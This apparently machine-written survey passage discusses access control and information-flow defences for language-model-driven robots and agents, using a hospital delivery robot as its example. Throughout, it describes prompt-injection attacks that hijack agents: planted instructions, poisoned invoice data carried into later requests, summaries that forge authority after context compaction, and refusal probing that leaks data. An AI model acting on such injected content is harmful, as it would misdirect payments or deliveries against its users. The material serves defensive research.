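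In *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a verifier decides whether data may be released. The system assigns a number to every user, agent, environment and item of data, with lower numbers for greater trust and sensitivity. An agent may read and act on data with its own number, may read but not act on data with a higher number, and may not read data with a lower number.

The verifier can change these numbers. It checks that less trusted data is safe and relevant to the task before an agent acts on it. It also removes whatever the recipient doesn't need from sensitive data before releasing it. For example, it could turn a nurse's note about an unsteady patient into an instruction to drive slowly near Station 101, so nobody would have to write a separate record for the robot.

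Li and colleagues tested SAFEFLOW with ten vision-language models in 332 scenarios involving misleading web pages, apps and operating-system screens. The rate of unsafe actions, which ranged from 56.3% to 78.9% across the models without SAFEFLOW, fell to zero for all ten. The same group built the benchmark, which measures unsafe actions on screens but not whether the verifier releases too much private data. The verifier was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it could make a wrong release decision even if the rest of the system enforced that decision perfectly.

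A single number also can't represent some ordinary hospital data. A confused patient's account of their own medication is private but unreliable, so it needs a low number for sensitivity and a high one for trust. FIDES can represent both because it labels sensitivity and trust separately.

### Planning before reading

Another way to keep untrusted data from changing a plan is to finish the plan before reading the data. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete program for each request, using a small language with six kinds of step, including calling a tool, retrieving a stored result, querying an isolated model and branching on a condition. The planner receives the request and descriptions of earlier results, but not the results themselves.

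A separate program then works through the plan and calculates the label of every value before anything runs. If a step would send data to the wrong place or use untrusted data where the policy forbids it, SPA refuses the whole plan. The planner gets no second attempt, because repeated feedback could help it find a version that passes for the wrong reason. The exception is output shown to the user, where SPA replaces a forbidden item with a redaction marker and displays the rest, though the marker still reveals that the item exists.

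SPA also keeps the labels on results it saves for later requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent reads an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday. When the user asks the agent to pay the invoice on Tuesday, the stored account number is still labelled untrusted, so the payment fails the check.

They tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests, using GPT-5.4 nano as the language model.

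| | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single request: tasks completed | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Single request: attacks that succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests: tasks completed | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Several requests: attacks that succeeded | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request test, about 53% of runs stopped at a label check, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. The checks prevented only four successful attacks out of 949, so planning first accounts for nearly all of the security in this test. The checks may still be useful against other attacks, because the attack in these tests mostly plants instructions, which a finished plan ignores anyway. Girrens and Wang say the tests only weakly cover attacks that stay in memory until a later request, such as the invoice.

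They suggest labelling individual fields and setting separate requirements for each argument of a tool. A hospital could then require a trusted delivery destination while allowing untrusted text in the message to the nurse. They also suggest raising an item's trust after an explicit check, which would be another form of approved release.

Planning first works less well for robots than for office software. SPA ends the request when a tool fails, so a blocked corridor or a dropped package would require a new request from the operator. The plan can include a branch for a blocked corridor, but every step in the branch inherits the label of the condition. If the condition depends on an untrusted camera reading, the robot may not be allowed to take the detour.

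### A route that reveals a room's status

FIDES tracks the data inside a tool call but not what an observer can infer from the choice of call. Costa and colleagues state this limit for software agents, whose sequence of tool calls may reveal information. A robot's choices may also reveal information, because other people can see many of them.

In *What does my knowing your plans tell me?*, Zhang, Shell and O'Kane (2018) describe an autonomous wheelchair in a house with a guest. A therapist should be able to confirm that the user goes outdoors each day, but shouldn't learn which bedroom the guest is in. The wheelchair avoids occupied bedrooms, so someone who knows its plan and sees enough of its actions or sensor readings can sometimes work out that the guest is in the master bedroom.

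They calculate what an observer can infer by keeping only the runs that pass three tests:

possible runs = runs matching what the observer saw ∩ runs the building allows ∩ runs the known plan allows

A privacy rule then limits what may be true of all the remaining runs. Suppose that in a hospital, R1 can reach Station 101 by a short route past Room 12 or a longer one around a courtyard. It takes the short route unless Room 12 is in isolation. A visitor sees it take the longer route.

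| What the visitor knows | Runs that remain possible | What the visitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| R1's exact plan | Isolated, long route | Room 12 is in isolation |
| Only the building's layout | Isolated, long route; not isolated, long route | Nothing certain |
| That R1 always takes the long route | Isolated, long route; not isolated, long route | Nothing certain |

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a small computer model of the house. The plan broke the privacy rules when the observer knew it exactly, but satisfied them when the observer knew only what the house allowed. Relying on a secret plan seems risky in a hospital, though, because staff and regular visitors could learn the robot's habits by watching it. Always taking the long route is more robust but slows every delivery.

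R1 could compromise by taking the long route half the time when Room 12 is not in isolation. Suppose the room is in isolation on 10% of days. The probability of isolation, given that a visitor sees R1 take the long route, is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

This plan satisfies a rule against revealing that the room is in isolation, because the visitor can't be certain that it is. But the visitor's estimate has nearly doubled, and the rule doesn't limit that increase because it depends only on which runs are possible. The short route still reveals that the room is not in isolation.

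Zhang, Shell and O'Kane (2018), in *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge*, wrote a program that searches for plans that obey rules about what information they reveal. In their main example, a robot inspects a nuclear site and must report whether radioactivity is high without revealing the type of reactor. The robot has to learn the type, because the type determines where it must take the measurement.

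On a 3-by-4 grid, the search took 11 seconds on a laptop, assuming that the observer didn't know the plan. A harder search did not finish in a reasonable time. It assumed that the observer knew the plan, and it also had to choose which actions and observations should look alike. The harder search did solve a smaller problem, in which the robot had to hide which of two charging stations it had reached. The robot could have left its loop-shaped track at the next step, but the solution sent it around at least once more. The two exits also had to look the same to the observer.

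A hospital has far more than 12 squares, so it would probably need hand-written rules for a few sensitive places. SPA's treatment of branches offers a partial check, because a drive whose route depends on a confidential isolation record inherits the record's label. If the hospital had declared driving visible to everyone, SPA would refuse the plan. But it would also refuse any other drive that depended on the record, so R1 would have no approved way to avoid an isolated room.

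### Data that bypasses the planner

Labels in the planner have no effect on a separate program that sends data from the robot to its manufacturer. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, sent sensor and service-status data to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator.

The fuller study, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), reports that the servers are in China and that the connections began within seconds of start-up. It says a packet captured on 9 September 2025 covered the robot's physical state, environmental conditions and operational status. These findings are good evidence of regular, undisclosed telemetry, but weaker evidence that recordings of people left the robot. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* says only that the data "could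 potentially include audio, visual, and spatial data". Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, so independent measurements would be useful.

Even plain status data would be sensitive if it included the robot's position. A hospital could limit these transmissions by placing the robot behind a firewall that permits connections only to approved addresses. This works without interpreting the data or relying on the manufacturer's software. The firewall may also block security updates, which the G1 receives through another program with an outside connection, so somebody would have to download and install them separately.

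## Using action checks and read controls in one robot

A robot with both action checks and read controls passes several enforcement points between receiving a mission and recording its result. These points use different information, and a decision at one can undermine another.

### One delivery, from the first read to the last write

Suppose robot R1 has a signed mission to take package P1 to Station 101 before 14:30, and the hospital uses every type of control described so far. The delivery might go like this:

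| Step | What happens | What the enforcement point must know | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The planner searches the store for "Station 101" and receives the corridor map and the height of the delivery shelf | R1's identity and mission, who can hear R1, and the permissions on each record | R1's key, the record labels and the mission registry |
| Hide | The store returns a door code as a variable, so the planner sees only its name | Who may receive the code | The label on the code |
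| Authorise | The planner proposes driving to Station 101, and the verifier compares this with the mission | The mission, the time, R1's position and the source of each value | The operator's key, the clock, the normaliser and the position estimate |
| Check safety | A program checks the route and speed for hazards | Where people and obstacles are, and how quickly R1 can brake | The cameras, the map and the model of the robot |
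| Execute | R1 drives while a monitor keeps checking | Whether the mission is still active and R1 is following the approved motion | The registry and the wheel sensors |
| Confirm | A sensor in the shelf detects P1 | Which reading would prove the delivery | A sensor separate from R1's gripper |
| Write | R1 records the delivery and a bed parked across the side entrance | Who may read each new record | The labels on the data behind it |

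Chepuri and Srivastava also put authorisation before the safety check, which avoids analysing motions the mission forbids. The opposite order works too, provided the controller waits for both decisions. They prove that if both checks are correct, every action in the delivery is authorised and safe. The proof covers each action separately, so it holds for a delivery of any length, but it doesn't cover reads.

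The two kinds of control rely on some of the same information. The store uses R1's position to determine whether a door is on its route, and the verifier uses it to determine whether R1 may open that door. If the position estimate places R1 in the wrong corridor, the store may release the wrong code and the verifier may let R1 use it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety and reliability, warns that components that work individually can fail together because their assumptions conflict. In the hospital, the safety check might be designed on the assumption that the planner has already avoided every recorded hazard, although the store has withheld some of those records from the planner.

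In the last step, somebody also has to decide who may read each new record. If the planner writes the record after reading restricted notes, an information-flow label would limit the record to those allowed to read the notes, and other robots might never learn about the parked bed. It would be better for the camera program to record the bed directly, because that program hasn't read any notes. The hospital then has to trust the camera program not to describe the patient in the bed.

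### What a refusal reveals

Suppose Room 12 is in isolation and robots must avoid the stretch of corridor outside it. The planner is not allowed to read isolation records, but the verifier needs those records in order to refuse a drive along that stretch. The hospital can give the verifier its own identity and read permissions, and have it return only a decision. Giving the verifier this access makes the trusted part of the system larger and more attractive to attackers. Chepuri and Srivastava's design already relies on nine trusted components, including the clock and the key store, and none of them appears to need patient records.

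A refusal can also reveal what the verifier has read. AuthGuard-R returns a reason code, and a code such as `ROOM_12_ISOLATED` would give the planner the fact that the store withheld. The verifier could instead send the planner a general code, such as `ROUTE_UNAVAILABLE`, and write the full reason to a log that only ward staff can open. The planner would then have less information for repairing the plan, so it may propose several useless alternatives or call the operator more often.

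Even the general code leaks some information, because a manipulated planner could propose one stretch of corridor after another and note which ones the verifier refuses. A limit of five refusals per mission would slow the leak, but a robot that makes twenty daily deliveries could still collect a hundred refusals a day. Using the same code for wet floors and parked beds makes each refusal less informative, although a planner with a camera can often see that the floor is dry and clear and rule out both causes.

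Chepuri and Srivastava suggest testing attackers with different levels of access, since a large difference in their success may mean that the reason codes leak information. In the excavator tests of Heydari Shahna and colleagues, an attacking program received each decision with its reason and used both to improve its next attack. It made 5,120 attempts against the full system without starting an unauthorised motion. This is good evidence that the reasons don't help an attacker get past complete checks, but the tests did not measure what the attacker learned from the reasons.

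### When a read control hides a hazard

If a robot can't read patient notes, somebody has to write a separate instruction telling it to drive slowly past an unsteady patient. If the safety check can read the note, it can reduce the speed itself, much as the governance layer of Qin and colleagues can modify a call. But because the planner still can't read the note, it can't plan around the delay, and P1 may arrive after 14:30 even though another corridor would have been quicker. Visitors may also notice that R1 always slows down beside the same room.

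Safety checks that use a language model make this harder. If the store does not release a patient's profile to SafeGate, critical facts will often be missing and SafeGate should defer many deliveries to patients. The hospital could give the hazard analysis its own read permission and run it on a local computer, but then a second language model has access to patient data and can disclose it through its questions. For example, asking a visitor whether the patient's hand has healed reveals the surgery. The questions should go only to people who may read the profile, so some deliveries will wait for a nurse.

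### Permission that ends on the way

A permission or the robot's physical state can change after a check, so the excavator system checks again just before and during each motion. A version that required an identical state at the start of the motion also blocked every attack, but it refused 24 of the 120 harmless requests.

Stopping also involves a trade-off. When the operator closed the dumping site while the excavator was emptying its bucket, freezing the arm let at most 0.24 cubic metres of soil fall on the closed site, compared with 0.33 for the planned stop. But freezing the arm mid-swing exceeded the motor's torque limit, and the arm took up to 6.3 seconds to settle instead of 2.1. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that an immediate stop can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. Engineers therefore have to design and test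 a suitable stop for each kind of task.

Cancelling a mission also affects what the robot may read. The rule for door codes allows reads only while the mission is active. If the same rule covered the corridor map, R1 could not read the map after a cancellation, when it would need it to find its way back. The hospital should keep the map and a list of safe waiting places readable at all times, much as Chepuri and Srivastava authorise emergency actions in advance. However, a thief who takes the robot can probably read these records too.

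Several robots can also together exceed a limit that each of them respects. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of software agents, gives the example of a user who permits one purchase. An agent passes the task to two others, each permitted to buy one item, and they buy two. Something similar could happen in the hospital, because the planning layer of Zhou and colleagues can give a stuck robot's task to another robot. If R1 loses contact at Station 101 and the operator signs a new mission for R2, the patient may receive two doses, because each mission permits one.

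Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves the permitted quantity before acting. Checking what is left and reserving it must be one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item. If R1's result is unknown, the dose stays reserved, and R2 must wait until somebody has checked the shelf. Zhou and Zhang also point out that retries are hard to recognise because a planner may respond to a timeout by choosing another tool or splitting the request.

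### How summaries lose and invent authority

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary written by a language model, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied how compaction affects permissions in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. Most of their tests used Progent, a program that uses the user's latest message to determine which tool calls an agent may make.

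They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the agent inserted the summary as a user message, so a program like Progent would treat it as the user's words. In their banking example, a user asks how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent derives a new policy that permits it.

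In a controlled comparison, the position of the summaries strongly affected whether the policy named the attacker's account. It did so in 16 of 30 runs when the summary was in the position of a user message, and in none of 28 when the same summaries appeared as tool results.

Even a clear instruction from the user doesn't prevent the problem. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that contained a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed a payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a newer model wrote the policies, they still allowed it in 59% of cases. Policies derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

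Newer models are good at flagging planted instructions. They marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But they rarely flagged an account number that appeared as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness has no complete fix as long as the authorising program sees only text:

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV

Here p is the probability that the policy accepts a value from a genuine or a forged record. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If TV is 0.2, a policy that accepts 90% of genuine closure notices must also accept at least 70% of forged ones. If the forger copies the hospital's format perfectly, the policy must accept genuine and forged notices equally often.

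Authority can also get lost. When Fei and colleagues moved the summary out of the user's position, the user's earlier request moved with it, and a later request for a payment did not name the recipient. They also cite studies from 2026 in which stored memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on who may act on it, or recorded permissions that nobody had given. In the hospital, "Amir approved Storeroom 4 for today's delivery" could become "Storeroom 4 approved", and another robot might retrieve the shortened version a week later.

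AuthGuard-R avoids much of this because the signed mission is outside the conversation, so no summary can change it. However, if a language model drafts the next mission from a summary that includes the forged notice, the operator may receive a routine-looking form with Station 103 as the destination.

Fei and colleagues' solution is to let the agent read the summary while the authorising program receives only the user's original messages. Each message gets a cryptographic tag when it arrives, and a further tag fixes their order. If a message is missing, such as a cancellation, the program grants no permissions at all. They tested this in 40 attacked runs:

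| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Tagged user messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Tagged user messages | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Tagged user messages | User messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Request, without compaction | Whole conversation | 2 | 27 |

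Checking the tags took at most 0.4 milliseconds per request. The drop from 27 completed tasks to 19 is much more serious, but it seems to come from the summary. The agent completed 18 when it read the summary as a tool result without the tags. The tags also can't help when a user leaves a decision to a document. If the operator says "take P1 wherever the notice says", the forged notice determines the destination. These tests all used software agents, so the rates may differ for robots.

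For stored memories, Zhou and Zhang propose linking each claim in a summary to its original evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence. They expect this to be difficult when one sentence combines several sources. Huang, Liu and colleagues found in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) that messages between robots can also carry false authority.

### What each system covers

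In this table, "No" means that the published design describes no such control.

| System | Mission authority | Physical safety | Read permissions | Data flow | Verified effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthGuard-R | Yes | Needs a separate check | No | Only the source of each action field | No |
| Excavator system of Heydari Shahna and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Only the source of each command field | Monitors the motion, not its result |
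| SafeGate | No | Yes | No | No | Only its safety conditions |
| RoboGuard | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Governance layer of Qin and colleagues | Standing permissions and approvals | Limits on force, speed and place | No | No | Monitors for violations |
| ADF-EA | Conditions on each call, but no signed mission | Only limits in the contract | No | No | Yes |
| SROS2 | No | No | Yes, for live topics | No | No |
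| MemClaw | No | No | Yes, for stored records | Tracks origins only | No |
| FIDES | No, but some calls need trusted data | No | Checks recipients, not retrieval | Yes | No |

The entry for SafeGate's mission authority is open to dispute. Chepuri and Srivastava credit SafeGate with partial mission scope, but its contracts come from hazard templates rather than permissions signed by an operator. GateMem is left out because it measures whether models respect access rules but doesn't enforce them.

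No system in the table has a full entry for both mission authority and read permissions. A limited search of research preprints also found no robot system that enforces both and measures them together, though a wider search might find one. Liu and colleagues list defences that work together across layers as an open problem in robot security.

A hospital could combine the controls from several rows, but nobody seems to have measured how that would affect ordinary deliveries. If five independent checks each wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate deliveries, together they would block about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵).

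### One policy engine or several small checkers

Designers disagree about how much of this checking to put in one place. Fatmi argues that software agents need a single mandatory boundary that decides whether each action may run. Identity systems establish who may act, and monitoring records what happened, but neither decides whether a particular action should go ahead. If each application makes that decision in its own way, some actions may escape the check. Fatmi's argument concerns actions, but a unified engine for a robot would also have to decide which data the robot may read.

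Chepuri and Srivastava prefer separate gates for authorisation and safety. Each gate returns its own reasons and evidence, which makes a bad decision easier to trace. They particularly warn against putting both in one language-model prompt, because a single compromised model would interpret both the mission and the rules that limit it. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms small also supports separate gates.

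Zhou and Zhang don't take a side, but they show how separate checkers can each work correctly and still allow something forbidden. For example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a credential that lets the agent send any mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would also deliver the summary to Bob. In the hospital, the policy might let R1 use a door code only with the door controller. If the store receives the rule "R1 may read door codes" and the action verifier receives the rule "R1 may speak", R1 can announce the code in the corridor without breaking either rule.

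They write the requirement as

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy permits

Using the door code with the controller appears on both sides, but announcing it appears only on the left, so the translation has failed. A program can check for this kind of failure if the policy and the effects are expressed in a limited vocabulary and no effect bypasses the controls. Robots will often fail the second condition because their routes and speeds can reveal information even when they send no message.

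It also helps if the planner can see both kinds of permission together. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan, because a system can grant exactly the permissions a plan needs even when another plan would need fewer. Suppose R1 can reach Station 101 by the public corridor or by a storeroom that requires a door code and a supervisor's approval. If the supervisor agrees, the storeroom route will pass every check, even though the corridor requires neither permission. To avoid granting unnecessary permissions, the planner must compare what each route requires, and it should choose the corridor if P1 would still arrive on time.

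Using a single engine for both action checks and read controls has practical drawbacks in a robot. A monitor has to check permission many times a second during a motion, while a memory search can take more than half a second. If both used the same queue, a memory search could delay a stop. If the engine crashed, it would also block reads and actions at once.

The most sensible arrangement is probably one policy and one record of mission state, with small checkers at the store, the motors and the outgoing connections. Each checker can then stay simple and fast, and the operator has to cancel a mission in only one place. The hospital would have to retest the translation whenever the policy or a tool changes, and each checker would need a rule for what to do when it can't reach the shared record.
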